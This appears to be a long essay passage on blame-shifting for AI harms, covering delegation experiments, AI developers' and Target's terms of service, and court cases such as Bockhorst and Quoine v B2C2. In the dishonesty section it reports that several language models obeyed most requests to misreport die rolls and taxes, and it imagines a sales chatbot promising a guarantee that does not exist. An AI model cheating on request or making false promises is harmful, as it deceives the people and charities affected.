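Most of this scholarship treats blaming the machine as a mistake or an evasion. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system cannot be responsible and that treating it as responsible lets institutions escape responsibility themselves. But they argue that the public's complaints blaming AI contain information about what went wrong, and they sort those complaints into three kinds.

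"I don't know how it works" expresses ignorance and suggests that the designers or the deployer should have made the system easier to understand. "I couldn't change what it decided" expresses diminished control and suggests that the deployer took too much authority away from people. "It should never allow that to happen" condemns the system and suggests that it has crossed a moral line and that a technical repair won't be enough.

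In the triage case, the nurse might complain of having less control, and the family of not understanding the ranking. Investigating both complaints would mean examining the 40-second limit and how the software sets priorities, which might reveal the managers' decision. That is better than telling the family they are wrong to be angry at a computer. But Killoran and Park leave linking the kinds of complaint to legal outcomes to future research, so it isn't yet clear how often a complaint points to the right cause.

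Their approach also needs to distinguish between the people who blame an AI system. The family is reporting a harm with little information, while a hospital that blames its own software usually knows far more and may be choosing the explanation that does it the least damage. If the hospital has already convinced the family that the ranking was impartial, they may attribute the heart attack to bad luck and never complain.

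## Experiments on shifting blame to machines and agents

A hospital that blames its triage software presumably hopes the patient's family will be less angry with the hospital. Economists and psychologists have tested whether blame shifts this way, often in experiments where some volunteers divide small sums of money and others can pay to penalize them.

### Delegating to another person

The research began with human agents. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents were involved, and in many cases almost nothing. Principals tended to pick the agents who gave the least, so they could get a selfish result without naming a selfish amount. The experiments did not measure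 whom the recipients blamed.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting the losers punish. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player, the dictator, could split 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for the dictator and a second player and one each for the other two. The dictator could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the two potential losers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

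Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, the dictators lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating removed about 70% of the dictator's penalty for an unfair split. It also earned dictators more, an expected 5.93 points compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

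To find out whether dictators delegated for this reason, Bartling and Fischbacher also ran the game without punishment. Only 17% of dictators delegated, compared with 56% when the losers could punish. The samples were small, with about 35 dictators in each version, but the versions differed only in the threat of punishment, so this is strong evidence that some people delegate to escape blame.

In another version of the game, closer to using a machine, dictators could delegate to a computerized die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, the dictators lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose the unfair split themselves. The die removed a little over a third of the penalty, about half as much as a human delegate did. An AI agent probably falls between the two, because it chooses among options as a person does but, like the die, gains nothing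 from the choice.

### Delegating to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared human and artificial delegates. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For about half, the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay depended on the answers could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

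Even after a wrong answer, people gave small rewards on average. Participants who had relied on the algorithm got €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had used their own wrong answer, a significant difference (p = 0.041). With human delegates, the figures were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines make it easier to avoid punishment than people do. This evidence is weak, because they didn't test whether the first difference was significantly larger than the second.

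The human delegates may have been poor scapegoats because they had only got a puzzle wrong, whereas the delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's game had deliberately taken money from other people.

Participants did not noticeably exploit the leniency toward machines. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but the difference was not significant. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, and that is a good reason to let someone else's answers count instead.

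A more recent experiment also gives little sign that people use AI mainly to avoid blame. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could let a language model make their decisions in several economic games. They delegated 51% of decisions about whether to trust someone when other players could see that they had delegated, and 55% when the delegation was hidden. If participants had mainly wanted to avoid blame, hiding the delegation should have made it less attractive, since nobody can blame an AI without knowing it was involved. Delegating also spared participants from writing a justification, which may have been enough reason to do it.

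### Cheating by vague instruction

People may also use a machine to avoid asking openly for something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the first main study, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three each used a different method to tell a simple program how to report them.

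| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the program should report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, but the other three groups could choose whether to delegate. The pattern was almost the same among those who chose to delegate.

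The 15% figure depends on how the study defined cheating. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted every setting except "maximize accuracy" as at least partial cheating. Someone who moved it by one notch may not have thought of this as lying. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so they don't depend on this definition.

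Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people never have to spell out what they want. That could explain why honesty was low with the dial, but not why it fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. A rule to report every two as a six is as explicit as telling the lie oneself, so delegation itself seems to have made some people less honest.

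The researchers also expected more people to delegate when offered a vaguer method, but about half of the participants delegated regardless of the method offered. People took advantage of vague instructions when they had them, but did not seek them out.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. The human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though obeying would have earned them money.

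The fourth study replaced the die task with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then gave instructions for declaring their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. Across the two studies, humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, while the models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

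Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked better than a general reminder about honesty. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often. People are less likely to have changed what they ask for when they can be vague.

A business can easily give instructions as vague as the dial's. Suppose a furniture shop tells its sales chatbot to "maximize revenue", and the chatbot promises customers a ten-year guarantee that doesn't exist. The manager can truthfully say that nobody told it to lie. If the shop had to list what the chatbot could promise, somebody would have to write down the false guarantee. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. These studies show that vague instructions encourage cheating, but they don't show that the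 person giving them escapes blame, because nobody could punish the participants.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation with delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. What the task rewards may affect behavior more than delegation does.

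### Whether an audience accepts the excuse

Consumers can be more forgiving of a company when an algorithm, rather than a person, makes the mistake. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) told some of the 403 adults in one study that an investment company had lost its customers' money. Those who read that a computer program had made the error rated the company 4.55 on average, compared with 3.63 among those who read that a manager had made it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect in psychology. When there was no error, ratings did not differ significantly between companies that relied on algorithms and those that relied on employees.

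The effect also appeared when people decided how much money to donate. In another study, 157 people read that an electronics retailer had run an offensive fundraising advertisement for the World Health Organization. They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to how much of a mind people see in whatever made the error. They found that consumers reacted more harshly when the algorithm had human features such as a name, used machine learning, did a task that called for personal judgment, or interacted with the customer. A modern customer-service chatbot often meets all four conditions. Blaming the algorithm may therefore have worked better for older, hidden, rule-based software than for the AI systems companies now use.

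Admitting that people were watching the software may also weaken the excuse. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's advice that companies should highlight it when technology supervises an algorithm, but that when people do, "it may be wiser to not publicize it". This is sensible public relations, but it means a company benefits from hiding the role of people who could have prevented the mistake.

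The participants learned what had gone wrong from the researchers, who had no reason to lie. A company's own excuse may be less convincing. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Feier and colleagues, reports that Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for responding to a spike in demand. The public stayed angry, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

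Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, found the opposite of Srinivasan and Abi's main result. In three experiments, with 296, 169 and 176 participants, people were more inclined to avoid a brand after a chatbot failed them than after a human employee did. The first two experiments concerned restaurant reservations and the third doctors' appointments. The reaction was stronger when the service was more important to the customer. A humanlike chatbot did less damage than a plainly mechanical one, which also conflicts with Srinivasan and Abi's finding about human features.

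The two sets of results may measure different things. Srinivasan and Abi's participants mostly read about a company's mistake as outsiders, while those of Kuanr and colleagues considered a service failure from the customer's side. Kuanr and colleagues attribute the avoidance to distress, and suggest that customers feel less able to sort out a problem with a chatbot. A customer could blame nobody for a lost booking and still eat somewhere else next time, and losing that customer may matter more to the company than being blamed.

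Companies also use AI to advise employees, so they can say that the software recommended a bad decision. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how much such advice reduces punishment. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much of their own money to spend on reducing the decision-makers' pay.

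Evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.33 when an AI had recommended the selfish choice and 4.35 when a person had. Following bad advice cut the punishment by about a fifth, whoever gave it. Ignoring good advice raised it to 6.03 when the advice came from an AI and 6.21 when it came from a person. The study would probably have detected a one-point difference between AI and human advice, so its null result is some evidence against a difference that large. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, but did not punish them more.

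Blame may depend more on what a machine did than on its being a machine. An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* swapped the roles of a person and an AI in a story about hacking. When the one following instructions had moderate autonomy, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. An employee who carries out an AI's recommendation could therefore take most of the blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

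Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, likewise found no general difference in how much people blamed AI systems, humans and corporations, with one odd exception. Participants blamed an AI less, and thought it had known less, when it caused harm than when it caused none by luck. If that result holds up, people may be most willing to excuse an AI when it has caused harm, which is when its owner needs the excuse.

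Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* describes a YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets. Asked who was responsible for making sure a chatbot's information was accurate, 54% chose the company using it, 26% chose the developer, and only 3% chose the customer. But they were answering about chatbots in general, and they might be more lenient toward a particular company with a plausible story.

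### Who takes the credit

An organization that disowns its AI's failures also needs to keep the benefit of the AI's successes. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, delegating to a machine reduced the penalty for failure without reducing the reward for success. After a correct answer, people gave €2.70 to participants who had relied on the algorithm and €2.38 to those who had relied on themselves, a difference that was not significant. The researchers warn that companies could profit from this combination.

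A company can also choose whether an AI or a person delivers news to customers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a section of an online book, summarizes a 2021 paper in which Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found that customers respond better to a worse-than-expected offer if it comes from an AI and to a better-than-expected offer if it comes from a person. This is because customers see weaker intentions behind what an AI does. On this evidence, an airline would do best to have software refuse refunds and employees grant them. Bartling and Fischbacher quote similar advice from Machiavelli, who thought princes should leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favors themselves.

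People who use AI may also judge their own part generously. Srinivasan and Abi cite 2003 research that found a self-serving bias in how consumers assign responsibility after good and bad encounters with computers. People with this bias take credit for success and blame something else for failure.

Other studies have found no significant difference in how responsible people feel when they work with a machine rather than a person. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which players shared a decision about dividing money with either a machine or another person. The players' sense of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two cases. Leib and colleagues cite similar results for people who took advice from an AI or a human. These findings do not rule out a self-serving bias, since people may be just as quick to blame a human partner.

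People may also claim a result without feeling answerable for it. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, predicts that people who feel less control over the creative decisions in AI-assisted work will feel less obliged to answer for it. If so, a consultant could sincerely regard a report as their own and still feel that the software was to blame for its errors. That would be a psychological counterpart to the credit–blame asymmetry, which concerns what people deserve.

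Feier and colleagues had participants commit to a delegate before anyone knew which answer would count, so participants could not keep the successes and refuse the failures. Ratification is valuable to a principal because it offers that option. A closer test of asymmetric ratification would let participants see what an AI had done without permission and then choose whether to accept the result.

### Lawyers, contracts and repeat customers

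Laboratory experiments can show that a motive exists, but not how strongly an organization will act on it. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments could earn at most 60 cents from the die rolls. A company with millions of dollars at stake has more reason to cheat, but also more to lose if someone finds out.

Repeat customers could punish a company in ways these participants could not. Bartling and Fischbacher ran one version of their game for ten rounds. The losers kept punishing mainly the delegate, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The losers therefore didn't learn to blame the dictator from experience alone. But the groups changed at random every round, so participants couldn't recognize a dictator who had treated them badly and refuse to play again, as a foam supplier could with a company that cancelled its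 order.

In these games, the penalty depended on how much someone wanted to punish. Outside them, contracts and courts can separate what a company pays from how angry people are. A disclaimer can leave a furious customer with nothing, and a court can order a company to pay in full even if the public has forgiven it. The size of the penalties therefore doesn't indicate a deployer's retained share of loss in the monitoring model. Public attitudes can still affect a verdict, as Leib and colleagues point out, because ordinary people sit on juries.

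Organizations also divide work that one person did in these experiments. The same participant turned the dial toward profit and kept the money. In a company, a director may set the sales target, an engineer may turn it into an instruction, and a lawyer may decide months later whether to defend what the software did. None of them might ask for anything improper, which would make the result easier to disown. But the engineer might refuse, or the lawyer might insist on clearer instructions. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and a company's opponents can use that evidence in court.

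## How terms of service divide outputs, authority and losses

Companies often use their standard terms to settle in advance who pays for an AI system's mistakes. In late 2026, the terms of the large developers and one large retailer divided the gains and losses roughly as follows.

| Clause | Who takes the gain | Who takes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer owns the outputs | Customer | Customer, who answers for how it uses them |
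| No promise that outputs are accurate | Developer, which avoids the cost of a guarantee | Customer |
| The customer must review outputs or supervise agents | Developer, which leaves the checking to others | Customer, who pays for the checks and for what they miss |
| A cap on liability | Developer, in most disputes | Customer, for anything above the cap |
| The developer covers copyright claims | Business customer | Developer |
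| The customer covers claims against the developer | Developer | Customer |
| An agent's purchases count as the customer's own | Customer, if the purchase is a good one | Customer, if it is a bad one |

### What the customer owns and has to check

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its Claude models. Under the version in force in November 2026, customers own the outputs, and Anthropic gives them whatever rights it has in those outputs, "if any". The terms include "if any" because copyright may not protect text that no person wrote. OpenAI's business agreement, in effect since January 1, 2026, divides these rights the same way, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which automatically archives companies' terms.

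Consumers give AI providers more rights over their content than business customers do. Microsoft (2025) can copy, edit and publish consumers' conversations with its Copilot assistant without paying them, though it does not claim to own the conversations. Anthropic may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but its standard commercial terms bar it from training on business customers' content.

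The business customer owns the outputs and is responsible for checking them. Anthropic disclaims any promise that they are accurate and leaves each business to decide where it needs human review. The business must also warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. A business that puts a warning under its chatbot may therefore be meeting an obligation to its supplier as well as protecting itself.

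OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, told customers to check outputs "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement dropped those words but still made customers solely responsible for judging accuracy, so the change probably made little difference. OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation. That would help a customer whose software stopped working, but not one whose chatbot gave a wrong answer, unless the documentation had promised accurate answers.

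For some products, the duty is more specific. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely "primarily or solely" on its output for decisions about a patient. If a hospital gave a triage nurse 40 seconds per patient, the nurse would struggle to comply, and the hospital rather than the nurse would be in breach.

The same document covers "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents. Users decide what authority to give a dot, must set appropriate limits and review its actions, and are responsible for what it does. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), people should not rely on Claude's answers or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". This is good advice for answers but makes less sense for actions, because by the time someone checks an email an agent has sent, the recipient may have read it.

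Microsoft's consumer terms had the bluntest disclaimer, that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only". The same document also has rules for buying products through Copilot. After people noticed the disclaimer, Microsoft agreed that it needed updating, ITPro reported in *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

### Caps and indemnities

Anthropic's commercial terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's agreement also bases its cap on 12 months of fees. Its May 2025 version did not apply the cap to gross negligence or willful misconduct, an exception that Anthropic's terms do not state explicitly.

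Consumers can claim much less. Anthropic owes them at most six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover up to $120, and someone on the free plan up to $100.

The lowest liability caps for businesses apply to beta products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for a beta service at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud's *Service terms* set the cap at $25,000 or the customer's ordinary cap, whichever is less. Neither company indemnifies customers for beta products, and nor does OpenAI. These limits are defensible because customers can refuse to use a beta, but they give customers the weakest protection at the stage when the developer knows least about how its product fails.

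Copyright is the main exception. If someone sues a business customer because Claude's output infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, with no cap. It also covers claims about the data it used for training. OpenAI covers claims about outputs for its API and enterprise customers. Google Cloud offers one indemnity for its training data and another for outputs. Its April list of covered services (Google Cloud, 2026) included released versions of its Gemini models and of its image and video generators.

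OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's product. Read literally, that could exclude most commercial uses, since companies usually edit a model's text or put it into something they sell. Anthropic has a similar exception, but it applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change or combination, so a company that corrected a typo would be safer with Anthropic's wording.

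Under consumer terms, the user indemnifies the developer instead. Microsoft doesn't promise that Copilot's responses respect other people's copyright, and users agree to cover Microsoft's losses from claims about their use of it. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar promise by the user. A developer may therefore pay a business customer's legal costs but recover its own from an individual user. Individuals are no better able than businesses to prevent infringement, and may be using the same model. The terms more likely differ because businesses refused to buy without this protection and individuals never had the chance to ask for it.

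Business customers must also indemnify AI providers. Anthropic's customers must cover claims about the data they put in and about prohibited uses. OpenAI's customers must cover claims about any application they build. OpenAI's older terms also required them to cover claims about their inputs, and the 2025 version widened this to "Customer Content", which includes outputs. Google's cloud customers must defend Google against claims over their data or applications, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

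It is hard to know how typical these terms are. ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic* labels that type of clause "common" and reports it for 228 of 352 platforms (about 65%). But the tracker also covers travel sites and banks, and the label doesn't make clear whether the count includes indemnities that users owe to platforms, so the figure is poor evidence of how often AI developers protect their customers. Public terms also omit what large customers negotiate in private.

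### When an agent's purchase counts as the customer's own

In March 2026, while preparing to sell through Google's Gemini, the American retailer Target added a section to its *Terms & Conditions* for shoppers who let an AI agent use their Target accounts. According to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*, the agent needs the shopper's permission before it can sign in, fill a cart, and place or return orders. Under the section's central rule, quoted by TechSpot, the agent's purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you".

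If a shopper asks for a blender under $40 and the agent buys one for $400, the shopper could argue under ordinary agency law that the agent had no authority to spend that much. Target's clause settles that question in advance. Another clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, disclaims any guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances".

Shoppers must also review what the agent does and promptly report anything they believe is unauthorized, according to Futurism. This suggests that some purchases might still count as unauthorized, though a shopper who complains starts from a weak position. Returning an item such as a blender is probably easier than disputing whether the agent was authorized to buy it.

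Microsoft makes users "solely responsible" for actions they ask Copilot to take, and refers complaints about products to the merchant and complaints about payments to the bank. OpenAI similarly tells people to raise errors with their bank or payment provider. But the bank may not help. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A shopper who gave an agent access to a saved card will find it hard to show that the agent's use of it was unauthorized.

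The developer gives merchants little protection. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify it. Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a financial data company, says in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) that liability for unintended purchases is "being negotiated company to company", with no standards.

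Target's rule is the opposite of the European Law Institute's proposal for consumers' digital assistants. Target has a fair point, because it can't see what the shopper asked for, just as the foam supplier couldn't see the chair company's spending limit. But unlike the foam supplier, which only received an order, Target chose to open its shop to these agents and profits from what they buy, so it could reasonably require an agent to pass on the shopper's price limit with each order.

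### Where a $50,000 error comes to rest

Suppose the chair company puts a sales chatbot on its website and pays a developer $6,000 a year for the underlying model. A restaurant asks whether some upholstered bar stools meet the fire rules for public venues. The chatbot says they do, and the restaurant buys $20,000 worth. A fire inspector rejects the stools, so the restaurant opens late and loses another $30,000.

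If the chair company has no protective terms and a court holds it responsible for the answer, it owes the restaurant $50,000. Under terms like Anthropic's, it may have no claim against the developer, because the developer never promised accurate outputs and left human review to the customer. If it could prove a breach, it could recover at most $6,000, or $1,000 if the model was a beta. The chair company therefore bears at least $44,000 and probably the full $50,000.

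Now suppose the chair company's terms cap its liability at the price of the goods. It refunds $20,000, and the restaurant bears the remaining $30,000 of the loss. The chair company's share falls from 100% to 40%. If its terms validly excluded all liability for what the chatbot said, its share could fall to zero.

The restaurant might sue the developer instead. It has no contract with the developer, so the cap doesn't apply to it, but US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Even if the restaurant won, the developer might recover the $50,000 from the chair company. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the chair company had to cover claims related to its application, and no cap limited that duty. To recover the money under its own terms, Anthropic would have to connect the claim to the chair company's inputs or to a prohibited use, which would be harder. This difference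 could decide who pays the whole sum, even though the two developers' terms look similar.

If a rival manufacturer instead brought a copyright claim for the same $50,000 because the chatbot had copied its catalogue, the developer would probably pay all of it, unless one of the exceptions applied.

Except in copyright claims, the developer would pay at most 12% of this loss. Because the cap is tied to fees, the developer would owe the chair company no more if the wrong answer had cost $500,000. The cap therefore gives the developer hardly any extra reason to prevent a rare and expensive error, though concern for its reputation may.

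### Whether the terms are asymmetric

A developer that assigns every output to its customers gives up the good outputs along with the bad. If the chatbot had written a slogan that doubled the chair company's sales, the developer could not have claimed a share. The developer's terms are often harsh but not asymmetric, because it claims almost none of the good results and takes responsibility for almost none of the bad ones. The liability caps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms apply to both sides, although the customer is much more likely to suffer a large loss.

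The business as a whole is still unbalanced. The developer charges for wrong answers as well as right ones, and keeps the model while disclaiming what it produces. This is close to what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also let the company correct its own pricing errors "even after issuing an invoice or receiving payment". That clause covers billing, not AI, but it shows that the company saw the value of being able to undo its own mistakes. OpenAI's terms on agents give no similar right to a customer whose agent overpays.

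The copyright indemnities are better evidence against the charge. Developers accept uncapped losses from a risk that depends heavily on their own choice of training data, when they could have left that risk with customers too. But the indemnities also weaken the argument that developers can't take responsibility for what their models produce, because they show that developers can do so when customers insist and the risk is narrow enough to price.

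Clauses that treat an agent's acts as the customer's own prevent one kind of asymmetric ratification. A shopper bound by Target's terms can't keep the agent's bargains and disown its mistakes. If the chair company's foam supplier had a similar clause, the company would have to honor the $70,000 order.

The deployer has the most room to behave asymmetrically. It owns the outputs, so it can keep the benefit of what its chatbot does well, and the developers' terms don't stop it from disclaiming responsibility for the rest to its own customers. Anthropic requires part of that disclaimer. Whether deployers use this freedom selectively depends on their own terms and how they treat individual complaints.

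### The case for disclaimers

The best argument for disclaimers is that the deployer knows what the system is for. A developer can't tell whether someone will use an answer about fire rules to settle a bet or to decide on a $20,000 order. The chair company knows that restaurants ask about fire safety, and it could send those questions to an employee for a few dollars each.

Making developers cover losses would also raise their prices. Suppose a developer charges 2 cents an answer, and one answer in 100,000 causes a $50,000 loss. Covering those losses would raise the average price to 52 cents, 26 times the original price. People who use the model to write party invitations would then help pay for losses caused by the chair company's fire advice. It seems fairer for the chair company to check the risky answers or buy insurance, if it can find a policy that covers AI losses.

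This argument is strong for errors that depend on how a particular customer uses the model, but weaker for faults that affect every customer. If an update makes a model misread tables, thousands of deployers may each have to discover the problem, and only the developer can repair it. Rasmusen recommends placing the loss from an agent's mistake on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Applied here, that rule would put much of the loss on the developer.

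The argument also assumes that customers chose the bargain. A bank spending millions may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small shop must accept the published terms or go without. Many consumers don't know what they have accepted, so a low price can't compensate them for the risk. Anthropic's consumer terms put the disclaimers in capital letters "to make sure that you see it", but this only helps people who open the page.

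The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. If one of the stools caught fire and burned a diner, no cap would limit the diner's claim. The indemnities would only determine which company had to reimburse another, and a small chair company that had promised to cover a developer's losses might be unable to pay.

### Laws that can override the terms

Anthropic's commercial terms apply California law to most customers outside Europe. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury or violation of law. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that this also covers clauses that only limit damages for willful injury. California courts generally won't enforce an advance release from liability for gross negligence either. But two businesses can usually agree to limit liability for ordinary negligence, which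 is the most likely cause of a wrong answer about bar stools.

A customer can also argue that a term is unconscionable, which in California requires both an unfair process and an unfairly one-sided result. ConductAtlas suggests that OpenAI's cap of about $100 on its liability to consumers might face this challenge. Consumers have a better chance than businesses because they have less power to negotiate.

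British law is stricter. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Between businesses, a term that excludes liability for other losses from negligence must be reasonable, and courts consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the customer knew about the term. On that test, the chair company's promise to refund the price of the stools is more likely to be upheld than a clause excluding liability for everything its chatbot says. Google Cloud's liability cap for unfinished products already does not apply to fraud, or to death or injury caused by negligence.

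Under a 1993 European Union directive, standard terms do not bind consumers if they create a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. ConductAtlas notes that EU and UK consumer law may limit broad indemnities like the one OpenAI asks of its users. The directive doesn't protect businesses, though Germany applies a similar test to standard terms between companies.

These laws help only if somebody brings a claim. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's business agreement both send disputes to private arbitration, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. A customer disputing a $400 blender or a $2,000 loss may sensibly decide that challenging an unfair clause isn't worth the trouble, so the clause keeps its effect even if a court would have struck it down.

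## Disputes over what AI systems said or agreed to

Some customers do go to court, and companies were blaming their computers there decades before AI agents existed.

### Contracts that computers made

Early on October 4, 1969, Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas had a car accident in which a pedestrian died. His State Farm insurance had lapsed in August because he hadn't paid the premium. Later on the morning of the accident, he mailed a check for six months' coverage and told his local agent about the crash. The agent sent the check to the regional office but didn't mention the accident. State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, about 45 minutes before the crash.

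State Farm's claims staff knew about the accident several days before the reinstatement notice went out, but the company waited until November 18 to tell Bockhorst that he wasn't covered, and then refunded his premium. It argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse him, because the reinstatement came from the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer". The dispute involved the damage to his car and another person's claim for more than $10,000.

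In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the insurer to the policy. The judges treated each part of the company as knowing what the other parts knew. They wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and blamed the error on employees who had left the accident out of the computer's input.

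The computer routinely handled payments like this one, and State Farm would presumably have kept the premium if Bockhorst had driven home safely. Keeping such premiums while denying coverage after an accident would be asymmetric ratification, though the court had no reason to ask about other customers. Its reasoning depended on employees' knowledge of the accident. An insurer whose software handles both payments and claims could argue that no employee knew of an accident, although the Tenth Circuit also considered facts that would have led a prudent person to inquire.

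In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, programs made the contracts on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing orders that kept trading going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so they gradually ran out. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

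The trading firm B2C2 had the cheapest remaining offers, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin, then worth a little under $4 million, for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although under its terms a completed order was "irreversible".

Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website, which said it "may cancel" a trade made at an "aberrant value". Such a term would have let Quoine choose whether to cancel an aberrant trade or let it stand. The trial judge found that the notice was never part of the contract, and the appeal court agreed that no term allowed the cancellation. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake.

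### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price. If one side should have known of the mistake but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the 13 trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

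The court looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace each price to a decision the programmer had made. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to take advantage of that mistake. They also considered anything the programmer or the person running the software learned before the trade, so someone who discovered the problem and let the program keep running could not claim ignorance.

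The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price so that the software could keep running when the exchange had too few orders to copy. He had lowered it twice from a much higher figure and thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The appeal judges thought this email was inconsistent with a plan to exploit such a breakdown.

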